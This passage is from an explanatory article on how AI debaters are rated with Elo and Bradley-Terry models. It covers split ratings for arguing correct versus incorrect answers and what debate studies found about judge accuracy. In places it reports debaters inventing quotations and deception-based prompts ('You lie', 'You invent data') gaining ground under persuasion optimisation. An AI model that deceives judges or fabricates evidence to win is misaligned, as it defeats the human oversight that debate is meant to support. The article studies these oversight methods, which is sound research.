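The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a mild assumption that ratings are not extreme. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) covers both this approach, called maximum a posteriori estimation, and maximum likelihood. A simple method is to give each debater a few imaginary results. Suppose a debater wins all 20 of its debates against an opponent rated zero. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss gives odds of 21 to 1 and a rating of 529. Adding half a win and half a loss gives odds of 41 to 1 and a rating of 645. The debates are evidence that the debater is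 much stronger than its opponent, but the size of the estimated gap depends on the assumption.

Matches with hundreds of verdicts make clean sweeps unlikely, and so does Swiss pairing. Small tournaments with random pairings are more exposed.

### Anchors and the meaning of a rating

Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, as does adding the same number to every Elo rating. The results therefore determine only the differences between ratings. To report actual numbers, researchers choose an anchor by setting either one debater's rating or the average rating to zero.

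Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1, writing one draft per argument, to zero. Across their model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling then has a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 has 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 has −60. If GPT-3.5-Turbo were set to zero instead, these ratings would be 201, 139 and 0. Either way, GPT-4-Turbo is 201 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the formula predicts that it wins 76% of their debates.

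A debater's rating of 141 is not comparable to a chess rating of 141. Chess ratings run into the thousands because Elo kept a tradition that put strong club players at about 2000, though he noted that other numbers would have worked as well. Ratings from two tournaments are also not comparable unless something connects them, such as a debater that took part in both. Hunter makes the same point about a single tournament, where two groups cannot be compared if no member of one ever meets a member of the other.

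Percentages of a rating are meaningless for the same reason. *Optimizing for Persuasion* improves a set of debating prompts over 20 generations and reports that one family of prompts rose to over 750 Elo, a "69% performance increase." That is a gain of about 300 points, which would have been about 30% if the starting rating had been 1,000. Elo compares his scale to Fahrenheit and Celsius, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not.

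Arnesen and colleagues report each model's rating as a win rate against an average debater, which is a more familiar number. Their model's rate is 31% before debate training and 67% after full training. Converting these rates back to ratings gives about −139 and +123, a gap of 262 points, which predicts that the trained model beats the untrained one 82% of the time. When the two debated each other, the trained model won 82.5% of the time. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test because the data used to fit the ratings included these debates.

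A debater's win rate against an average debater can differ from the average of its win rates. In the three-debater example, A is rated 86 points above the average, which converts to a 62% win rate, but A won 67.5% of its debates. The two differ because the average rating includes A's own high rating, while A debated only B and C.

### The check against TrueSkill

Khan and colleagues also rated their debaters with TrueSkill, which Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* attributes to Microsoft Research. TrueSkill represents what is known about each player's skill as a bell curve, centered on the best estimate, that narrows as results reduce the uncertainty. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.998 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 0.997 with Claude 2.1 and 0.989 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both methods produced the same rankings.

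The correlation between the two methods shows that the ratings do not depend much on the fitting procedure. An optimiser that had stopped too early, or a few lopsided matches with too much influence, would probably have made the methods disagree. The correlation is weaker evidence about the size of the gaps between ratings, because it ignores scale. If every gap were 20% larger under one method than under the other, the correlation would still be 1.

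The check cannot test the assumption, shared by both methods, that one number per debater is enough to predict who wins. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Both methods would give the three debaters about equal ratings and predict 50% for every match, so their predictions would agree but be wrong for all three pairs. Both methods also use the same verdicts, so they would reproduce any bias in the judge.

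Elo considered a rating system valid if it could forecast scores. This test is stricter than checking whether two fits to the same matches agree, because the forecasts can be wrong about games that weren't used to fit the ratings. He applied it to the tournament at Wijk aan Zee, using ratings from before it began. By chance alone, about half of the 16 players should have missed their predicted scores by more than 1.27 points, and five did. The same test is possible for debaters, because Khan and colleagues' ratings give a predicted win rate for each of the 150 pairs that never met.

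## Separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer

The case for debate depends on how a debater's skill at defending correct answers compares with its skill at defending incorrect ones, and a single rating can't separate the two. Khan and colleagues therefore also fit two ratings for each debater, one for the correct side and one for the incorrect side. The debater's correct-side advantage is the first rating minus the second.

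### Two players per debater

The method treats each debater as two players, a C player when it defends the correct answer and an I player when it defends the incorrect one. Since every question has one correct and one incorrect answer, every debate is between a C player and an I player.

If E₁ᶜ is the correct-side rating of D₁ and E₂ᴵ is the incorrect-side rating of D₂, Khan and colleagues' equation is

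ω_C(D₁, D₂, J) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400))

where ω_C is the win rate of D₁ when it defends the correct answer to every question. The side swap gives a second equation, with E₂ᶜ and E₁ᴵ in place of E₁ᶜ and E₂ᴵ. Each match therefore supplies two win rates. The 20 debaters have 40 ratings, of which 39 are free once an anchor sets the zero point.

Kenton and colleagues also rate each debater separately for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer, so their five debaters become ten players. They fit the ratings by likelihood because they found it worked better than squared error with small numbers of games. Their formula divides rating differences by 500 instead of 400, so 100 of their points equal 80 on the usual scale.

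*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the same construction for sports, treating a team at home and the same team on the road as separate entities, each with its own strength. It also describes a simpler model in which all teams share one home advantage. Applied to debate, the simpler model would have 20 free parameters for 20 debaters instead of 39, and its ratings would be more precise. But it would assume that arguing the correct answer helps every debater equally, and researchers want to find out whether it helps stronger debaters more.

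### The advantage and judge accuracy

The main consequence of the equation comes from setting D₁ and D₂ to the same debater. The match is then self-play, and the win rate of the C player is judge accuracy. If A = Eᶜ − Eᴵ is the debater's correct-side advantage, the model predicts

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

An advantage A of zero gives 50% accuracy, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Conversely, A = 400 log₁₀ (accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), so an accuracy of 70% corresponds to an advantage of 147 points. These conversions follow from the model by algebra, but an experiment can test whether the model is right.

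Under the model, the correct-side advantage and self-play accuracy are two estimates of the same quantity. Khan and colleagues report, as separate results, that the advantage and judge accuracy both grow with a debater's aggregate rating. If the model holds, the second result follows from the first, because accuracy always rises with the advantage.

The second result is still informative because Khan and colleagues measured it on 400 self-play questions, none of which appeared in the cross-play matches. The accuracy figures therefore show that the pattern carries over to new questions and to opponents of equal strength. A stricter check would convert each debater's advantage into a predicted accuracy and compare it with the measured one. A mismatch could mean that the rating model is wrong or that one set of questions was easier.

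Arnesen and colleagues fit only one rating per model and measure judge accuracy in self-play. This loses little information, because the formula converts each accuracy into a rating advantage for the side arguing the correct answer. However, they cannot check that advantage against a second estimate unless they also separate their cross-play results by side.

### When cross-play determines the advantage

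Estimating a model's advantage from arguing the correct answer is hard using cross-play alone. Suppose X beats Y in 80% of debates when X defends the correct answer, and Y beats X in 70% when Y does. These win rates put X's correct-answer rating 241 points above Y's incorrect-answer rating, and Y's correct-answer rating 147 points above X's incorrect-answer rating, but very different sets of ratings fit both results exactly.

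| | X correct | X incorrect | Y correct | Y incorrect | Self-play accuracy of X | Self-play accuracy of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 241 | 47 | 194 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Second set | 241 | −53 | 94 | 0 | 84% | 63% |

In the first set, both debaters have an advantage of 194 points. In the second, X has 294 and Y has 94. The average is 194 in both cases, and that average is all the matches can determine. The algebra is short:

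(E₁ᶜ − E₂ᴵ) + (E₂ᶜ − E₁ᴵ) = (E₁ᶜ − E₁ᴵ) + (E₂ᶜ − E₂ᴵ) = A₁ + A₂

The win rates determine the left-hand side, and therefore the sum of the two advantages, but the data don't determine how much of that sum belongs to each debater.

An optimiser's output does not show this. If the optimiser starts with every rating at zero, as Khan and colleagues' does, it will settle on the first set, because nothing moves it towards a different split. The two debaters would then appear to have equal advantages only because of the starting point.

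A third debater solves the problem if all three debate each other. Suppose the advantages of X and Y sum to 388, those of X and Z to 444, and those of Y and Z to 244. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives twice X's advantage, so X's advantage is 294, Y's is 94, and Z's is 150.

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives the standard condition that, once an anchor sets the zero point, the matches determine the ratings if they link all the players, directly or through other players. Here there are 2n players, because each of the n debaters counts as both a C player and an I player.

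The matches can link all the debaters without linking all the players. Each match pairs one debater's C player with another's I player, so a route that starts at a C player and follows the matches alternates between I and C players. If the route returns to the first debater after an even number of matches, it ends at that debater's C player. If it returns after an odd number, it ends at the I player, which connects the debater's two players. The matches therefore determine every rating if and only if they link all the debaters and include at least one odd cycle, meaning a closed loop of three, five or another odd number of debaters in which each met the next. The advantages alone can be determined even if the debaters form separate groups that never meet, as long as each group contains an odd cycle.

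Having more win rates than free ratings doesn't guarantee that each debater's advantage can be determined. Four debaters who play in a ring produce eight win rates for seven free ratings, but their individual advantages remain undetermined because the only loop has an even number of members. Without an odd loop, the debaters can always be divided into two groups so that each debater plays only members of the other group. Raising every advantage in one group by 50 points and lowering every advantage in the other by 50 can then leave all the predicted win rates unchanged.

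Some natural designs have this flaw:

- An experimenter might test ten new debaters, each against the same reference opponent.
- A laboratory might run its new models only against its old ones.
- A Swiss tournament with an even number of players might stop after two rounds. Any loop would alternate between first-round and second-round matches, so its length would be even.

A full round-robin among three or more debaters always contains a triangle. Khan and colleagues' four-round Swiss tournament also passes the test, because its matches link all 20 debaters and include several triangles, such as the one formed by the GPT-4-Turbo versions with best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 sampling.

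Splitting debaters by another criterion can change the condition for determining all the ratings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* computes separate ratings for arguing in line with a model's prior beliefs and for arguing against them. Two models with opposite beliefs can each argue for their own belief in the same debate, so players of the same kind can meet. In a joint fit, two models would be enough to determine all the ratings if they agreed on some questions and disagreed on others.

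Self-play removes the difficulty in the standard case. A self-play match sets a debater's C player against its own I player, so it acts as an odd cycle of length one. If the other matches link all the debaters, one self-play match is enough in principle to determine every advantage. The home-and-road version of the model can't use self-play because a sports team cannot play itself.

Self-play also takes fewer debates to measure the advantage. If debates are independent and win rates are similar, estimating three debaters' advantages from a three-way round-robin takes about three times as many debates as measuring them in self-play to the same precision. Longer odd cycles require even more debates, and errors accumulate for debaters connected to a cycle only through a chain of others. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) makes the wider point that estimation error depends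 on how efficiently information spreads through the network of matches.

Fitting the ratings only to cross-play debates leaves self-play accuracy as an independent test of them. Including the self-play debates makes the ratings more precise but removes that test.

Even a well-connected tournament can produce infinite ratings. Butler and Whelan apply the usual condition for finite ratings to the split players. Splitting makes infinite ratings more likely because each player has only half of its debater's results. A debater that conceded whenever it had to defend the incorrect answer would have an incorrect-side rating of minus infinity and an infinite advantage, while its correct-side rating could still be finite.

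### How the aggregate rating compresses differences

The correct-side advantage also affects the aggregate rating, which comes from side-swapped win rates. Suppose D₁ is 100 points better than D₂ on both sides, and both have a correct-side advantage of A points. D₁ is then A + 100 points above its opponent when it defends the correct answer and A − 100 points below when it defends the incorrect one. Its side-swapped win rate is the average of its win rates in these two cases, and the aggregate gap is the rating difference that would predict that average. These numbers follow from the model and are not measurements.

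| Correct-side advantage of both debaters | Self-play accuracy | Side-swapped win rate of D₁ | Aggregate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 64.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 92 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 60.4% | 74 |
| 300 | 84.9% | 57.5% | 52 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 54.9% | 34 |
| 600 | 96.9% | 51.8% | 12 |

If arguing the correct answer gives no advantage, the aggregate gap is the full 100 points. If it gives an advantage of 400 points, D₁ wins 94.7% of its debates on the correct side and 15.1% on the incorrect side. The average is 54.9%, which corresponds to a gap of only 34 points. D₁ is still 100 points better than D₂, but the debater arguing the correct answer now wins most debates.

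For small differences, the aggregate gap is roughly the true gap multiplied by 4α(1 − α), where α is self-play accuracy. The factor is 1 when the judge is at chance and falls towards zero as the judge approaches perfect accuracy. At 76% accuracy it is 0.73, and at 91% it is 0.33.

If the two debaters have different advantages, the same calculation works with the average of those advantages. A debater's midpoint is the average of its correct-side and incorrect-side ratings, and the true gap is the difference between the two debaters' midpoints. The debater with the higher midpoint always wins more than half of a side-swapped match. Compression therefore doesn't reverse the result of any single match, but it distorts the sizes of the gaps, even within one tournament. If stronger debaters have larger advantages, equal steps in skill look smaller near the top of the aggregate scale than near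 the bottom.

The distortion also favours some kinds of improvement over others. Suppose a debater is rated 200 points higher when arguing the correct answer than when arguing the incorrect one. One improved version gains 200 points on the correct side only, and another gains 200 on the incorrect side only. Against the original debater, the first wins 57.5% of side-swapped debates, an aggregate gap of 52 points, and the second wins 63.0%, a gap of 92 points. The first gains less because the original already wins 76% of debates against itself when arguing the correct answer, so the same rating increase on that side adds fewer wins. An experimenter who chose between the two versions by their win rates against the original would pick the second, even though its self-play accuracy is 50%, compared with 91% for the first.

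The two versions would tie if they debated each other, since their midpoints are equal. But one is 52 points above the original and the other is 92 points above, so no set of aggregate ratings can fit all three results. In general, if Khan and colleagues' equation for the split ratings holds exactly and advantages are not zero, their equation for aggregate ratings can hold only approximately.

Aggregate ratings from tasks with different advantages are therefore not comparable, even if the debaters and the judge are the same. A 50-point spread on a task where the correct answer usually wins may reflect larger differences in skill than a 70-point spread on a task where correctness has little effect. Kenton and colleagues found that aggregate ratings differed less on tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see than on tasks with a hidden text. They suggest that the judge depends more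 on the debaters when a text is hidden. Compression may also contribute, because they found that arguing for the truth was especially easy when nothing was hidden. Comparing the spread of midpoints would help separate the two explanations, since the model's compression does not affect midpoints. Compression also depends on how the experimenter scores a match. The figures above assume that each verdict counts separately, so they do not apply to Arnesen and colleagues' rule, which averages the judge's confidence over both sides before declaring a winner.

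## What rating tournaments have found

Khan et al. and Kenton et al. rated the two sides separately and found that debaters are more persuasive when they defend the correct answer. In debates about a hidden text, judges also become more accurate as the debaters' aggregate ratings rise, though sometimes by only a few percentage points. The evidence for this from other tasks is weak. The table lists four studies that compared ratings with judge accuracy.

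| Study | Debaters | Main judge | Task | Judge accuracy as ratings rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 20, from four models | GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden story, three rounds | Rose, with a strong correlation |
| Kenton and colleagues | 5, from four models | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Several tasks, opening arguments only for the ratings | Rose on hidden-text tasks, little change on others |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Checkpoints of one model | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden story, two rounds | Rose by 4 percentage points |
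| *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* | 35 prompts at a time for one model | A Qwen 2.5 model | Hidden story | Rose, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run |

### The advantage of the correct side

Khan and colleagues built their debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. All four models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models debate. They are still the most detailed evidence on how persuasiveness relates to accuracy.

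With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, all 20 debaters had higher ratings when defending correct answers than when defending incorrect ones. This gap was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings, so whatever made a debater more persuasive helped it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues' five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. All five had a positive correct-side advantage, but it did not clearly grow with aggregate rating. It seemed to grow slightly on tasks with a hidden text and showed no clear trend on tasks where the judge sees everything.

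The amount of data may explain part of this difference. Each of Khan and colleagues' debaters defended the correct answer in 1,164 debates. Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 debates in all, so each of their debaters defended the correct answer in about 100, spread over several tasks. With 100 debates, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo points. The advantage of defending the correct answer is the difference between two ratings, each about this uncertain, so it could have grown by 50 points from the weakest debater to the strongest without showing clearly in the results.

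### Judge accuracy and aggregate rating

Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy correlated strongly with debaters' aggregate tournament ratings. With best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters, the judge answered correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a rating advantage of about 200 points for the side arguing for the correct answer.

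The judge became more accurate even though the researchers chose drafts only for persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence that debate between ideal players brings out the truth. Their human judges reached 88% accuracy, but the final test with people used only best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters, so the upward trend in accuracy comes from model judges.

The trend also has fewer independent data points than debaters, because the debaters were built on only four models, and Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness. When their published win rates are converted to Elo gaps, sampling more drafts has a large effect on weak models and a small one on GPT-4-Turbo.

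| Match, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Win rate of the first debater | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best-of-16 against one draft | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-4 against one draft | 59.9% | 70 |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 55.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-8 | 50.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-32 against best-of-8 | 50.9% | 6 |

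Going from one draft to best-of-16 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating by 214 points and Claude 2.1's by 109 (the sum of the two gaps in the table). The one-draft and best-of-16 versions of GPT-4-Turbo never debated each other, but a chain of matches through other GPT-4-Turbo debaters implies a gap of about 73 points. Aggregate ratings understate differences between debaters when the correct side usually wins, but correcting for this at 76% accuracy raises the 73-point gap only to about 100.

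Extra drafts beyond best-of-8 made no measurable difference to GPT-4-Turbo's rating. Khan and colleagues suspect that best-of-32 gained nothing because they sampled it at a higher temperature, which may have made the drafts too varied. The top debaters have nearly equal ratings, so it is unclear from these results whether accuracy keeps rising with persuasiveness at the top of the scale. Arnesen and colleagues likewise call the relationship ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

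Some debaters used critique-and-refinement. A critic model that has read the story writes several critiques of a draft, a second model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. This was less effective than best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques won only 50.4% of its verdicts against the same model with one draft and no critique.

Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, ratings and judge accuracy both varied less between debaters. They describe the overall effect of debater strength as relatively small, and say that Khan and colleagues' finding may not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

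In one of their comparisons, best-of-4 sampling seemed to raise Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Their version of best-of-N had Gemini Pro 1.5 compare its own four drafts with each other, while Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score each draft against a placeholder reply from the opponent, and this difference may matter.

The correlation of 0.89 in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* looks like much stronger support, but all the debaters are the same language model with different prompts telling it how to argue. The study starts with 35 prompts in seven families, such as Rationality ("You use logical deduction to win debates"), Authority and Emotional Appeal. In each generation, debaters with different prompts debate each other, the study drops the lower-rated half of the prompts in each family, and a language model writes variations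 on the rest.

The researchers keep one family, Inept Persuasion, bad by dropping its best prompts in each generation, so that they can check that the ratings detect poor debating. The ratings do detect it. In a run with 100 questions, the family's average rating stayed below 300 while Rationality's rose above 750, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts that Rationality wins at least 93% of debates. But the family also affects the correlation between rating and accuracy, because a cluster of deliberately bad debaters far below the rest can make it high even if rating and accuracy are unrelated among the competent debaters.

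The figure of 0.89 comes from a different run, with a 7-billion-parameter model and only 10 questions, so each question accounts for 10 percentage points of accuracy. It is evidence that ratings can separate very weak debaters from competent ones, but not much evidence about whether accuracy keeps improving among good debaters.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Consultants have no opponents, so researchers measure their persuasiveness by how often the judge accepts the answer they argue for. Khan and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling and critique-and-refinement to consultants and found that judges were less accurate when they accepted the consultants' answers more often, the opposite of the debate result. Extra drafts helped consultants more when they defended incorrect answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because developers had already trained the models to argue well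 for true answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for false ones.

Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge agreed with their most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time but was 54% accurate, barely above chance. At 54% accuracy and 90% agreement, the judge would have accepted 94% of the consultants' correct answers and 86% of their incorrect ones.

Consultancy looks bad when the judge agrees with almost anyone. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a consultant to win the approval of their fine-tuned judge, which agreed less readily. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 36% to about 50% with no detectable trend in accuracy, whereas greater persuasiveness had reduced accuracy with the more agreeable judge.

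The study's other comparisons suggest that most of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from letting the judge consider both sides. The judge was 68% accurate when it heard one consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants, one arguing for each answer, and 75% when it read both consultants' arguments together. It was 77% accurate with debate, in which each side can also reply to the other.

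### Training debaters to win

In practice, a developer would use debate to train a model, and best-of-N sampling is only a stand-in for that training. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 models, then had it debate itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the model's side at the end of the resulting debates, and training made the speech with the higher reward more likely. The training did not use the correct answers.

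Training raised the model's rating by 262 points. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 of the 433 questions. This improvement was highly statistically significant but small next to the gain in persuasiveness. A rise in accuracy from 75% to 79%, for example, adds only 39 points to the rating advantage of arguing the correct side. The comparison is rough because Arnesen and colleagues' scoring rule puts their ratings on a different scale, but it suggests that most of what the model learned helped it about equally whether it argued the correct side or the incorrect one.

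Arnesen and colleagues name Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* as the only previous work to train debaters for overseeing AI, and say that it found no significant increase in judge accuracy. It used single-turn debates and trained the debaters by reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues describe the same work more favourably, as reporting promising results on QuALITY from debate without training, from training the debaters and from training the judge. The two descriptions are compatible if the improvement came mainly from something other than the debaters' training.

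Optimising for persuasion can also reward dishonest tactics. In the 100-question run of *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, the Rationality family led for most of the 20 generations, but the Deception family, which started from prompts such as "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook it in the last two. That late lead may be chance, and a family's label describes its instructions, not how often its debaters lied. Still, the paper concludes that persuasion should not be the only goal of optimisation because it can encourage deception. Its main positive finding is that prompts selected for persuasiveness lost less accuracy on new questions than prompts selected for helping the judge answer correctly, in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. Prompts selected for helping the judge often had higher accuracy on the questions used for selection, so their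 accuracy had further to fall.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different tasks, and the task affects whether the debaters or the judge are the weak point. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause of these errors was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations, which a better debater can fix.

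Kenton and colleagues did a similar analysis of 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 of them from PrOntoQA, a logic task. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw. More persuasive debaters are unlikely to help much if the judge doesn't recognise a correct objection. Twelve debates are a small sample, but the difference fits the pattern in the ratings, where accuracy rose with debater strength on the reading tasks and hardly changed on the others.

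A judge that sees all the information can also ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. Before choosing QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tested debates between copies of GPT-4, with GPT-4 as judge, on ten standard benchmarks. Debate beat GPT-4 answering alone on only one, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

On QuALITY the judge can't read the story, and stronger debaters win partly by quoting more of it, which also tells the judge more about the story. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weak debaters more often invented quotations. Arnesen and colleagues' model quoted 96% more words after training. Mathematics and logic problems have no hidden text to quote, so debaters have to become more persuasive in other ways.

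A trend is also easier to see when the debaters differ widely in strength. Khan and colleagues' weakest debater won only 13.5% of its verdicts against a Claude 2.1 debater that ranked in the lower half. A study of only the best GPT-4-Turbo debaters would probably have found no trend. But the range of strength can't explain why Kenton and colleagues found a clearer trend on some tasks than on others, since they used the same five debaters and the same judge on every task.

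The effect of the method used to strengthen debaters is less clear. Khan and colleagues selected drafts with GPT-4-Turbo, which was also their main judge, while Arnesen and colleagues trained a much smaller model against their fine-tuned judge. Neither group applied both methods to the same model, so the larger improvement in Khan and colleagues' results could come from the method, the judge or the models. Selection among drafts may be a poor guide to training in one respect, because it can only choose among arguments the model would write anyway, while long training could lead the model to arguments it would otherwise almost never write, including misleading ones.

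### Recent tournaments and weak judges

Some newer tournaments include people as debaters and use topics with no agreed correct answer. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) fits two sets of Bradley–Terry ratings to 192 debates among 13 people and nine versions of language models. The first set uses winners picked by the debating platform, which applies formal rules of dialogue. The second uses the judgments of crowdworkers, who compare four-turn excerpts from different debates and say which is more persuasive. The first set is based on little data, with fewer debates than the 231 possible pairs of participants.

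*This House Debates AI* reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. Raters generally scored it above the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about equal on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. Raters' opinions also tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether a person or the model argued for it.

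These results show that language models can compete with skilled people at persuading an audience. But the two tournaments can't test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, because their topics have no correct answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers to programming problems and abstract visual puzzles as correct or incorrect. It does not rate its debaters. The stronger model proposes an answer and argues for it. A critic, another copy of that model, then decides whether it agrees and argues for its own view. In the baseline, a consultancy, the proposer argues alone, again for an answer it chose itself.

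The study measures the judge's labels by macro-F1, which averages the scores for identifying correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate improved macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings. Carro and colleagues also found that the benefit of debate varied among model judges.

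Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held where debate made no difference. One judge for which it made no difference, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

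The gap between debater and judge in problem-solving ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. In the successful pairing, the debater solved 74% of the programming problems by itself and the judge solved 65%. The gap was at least as large in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the debater and judge solved 68% and 59% in one and 65% and 52% in the other.

A persuasiveness rating does not measure either condition directly. A critic could earn a high rating from a judge that accepts confident statements without checking them, yet not help that judge spot wrong answers. The paper presents the two conditions as a hypothesis because five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

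## What the gap between correct-side and incorrect-side ratings measures

Every debater in the tournaments run by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had a higher rating when it defended the correct answer. The gap between a debater's two ratings measures how much defending the correct answer helps it persuade a particular judge. Khan and colleagues go further and take the higher correct-side ratings as a sign that, in debates on QuALITY, "telling the truth is easier than lying," and they may be right.

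A debater can defend the correct answer dishonestly, either by arguing for it while believing it is wrong or by inventing quotations to support it. If a debater defends an incorrect answer that it believes is correct, it is mistaken rather than lying. Experimenters who assign the answers control only which answer each debater defends, so the rating gap also reflects anything else that tends to accompany the correct answer.

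### Evidence in the text

Some of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only hard QuALITY questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called answerable and unambiguous. So each story contains text that supports the correct answer. The debater defending that answer can quote this text, while its opponent has to use passages that only seem to support the wrong answer.

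The gap also depends on how the wrong answer is chosen. Khan and colleagues used the one that readers found most tempting, whereas Kenton and colleagues picked one at random from each question's wrong options. A random wrong answer will often be easier to refute, so the same debaters would probably show a larger gap on Kenton and colleagues' version of a question without being any more honest.

Even the filtered questions differ in how much evidence is available. Khan and colleagues' human judges picked the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 26% of those debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on a large inference from the text.

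True answers usually have more evidence behind them, which is one reason to expect honest debaters to win, so better evidence is not simply a distortion. But the filters guarantee good evidence for the correct answer. Nobody could apply them to the questions that debate is meant for, because they require readers who already know the answer.

### The quote-checking tool

Khan and colleagues tested how much their quotation checker matters by having GPT-4-Turbo debaters use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both, as in the tournament. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone, because the debater with the incorrect answer could lie more easily. They were much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so letting debaters add their own arguments mostly helped the incorrect side. Khan and colleagues allowed both anyway because people find such debates more natural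 to read.

Under the rating model, self-play accuracy determines the gap, so the same debater, with the same honesty training and the same judge, would have a different gap under each of the three sets of rules.

The judge also has to use the checker's labels. With Khan and colleagues' early prompts, it accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They wrote a stricter prompt and tested it by altering the labels in debates on 150 questions. Judge accuracy was high when they marked the incorrect debater's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the correct debater's quotations that way. This is how the tool should work, but it also means that much of the correct side's advantage depends on a program that can certify its evidence.

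Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need their own equivalents, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. The gap measured on QuALITY is probably too optimistic an estimate for subjects that have no equivalent.

### Debaters that concede

Honesty training can also widen the gap, because it leads debaters to concede when assigned the incorrect side, sometimes even when the prompt tells them not to. Suppose the correct side wins 60% of debates in which neither side concedes, which is a gap of 70 points. If the incorrect side concedes in a fifth of all debates and the judge always accepts the concession, the correct side wins 68% overall and the gap rises to 131 points, nearly half of it due to concessions.

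Concessions were very sensitive to small prompt changes. Rewording part of the consultant's prompt made it concede on an extra 3% of all questions. When Khan and colleagues gave the incorrect side its own prompt with advice on deception, judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. On exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, debaters often conceded or pointed out the errors they had inserted into their own solutions, and no prompt fixed this.

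A debater can also give ground without conceding openly. In their 2026 comparison of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep its reasoning consistent throughout.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the gap grew with aggregate rating. Concessions probably don't explain this. A debater that concedes more has a larger gap but wins less often, so concessions alone would make the gap larger for debaters with lower ratings. The trend is therefore some evidence of a real advantage for correct answers.

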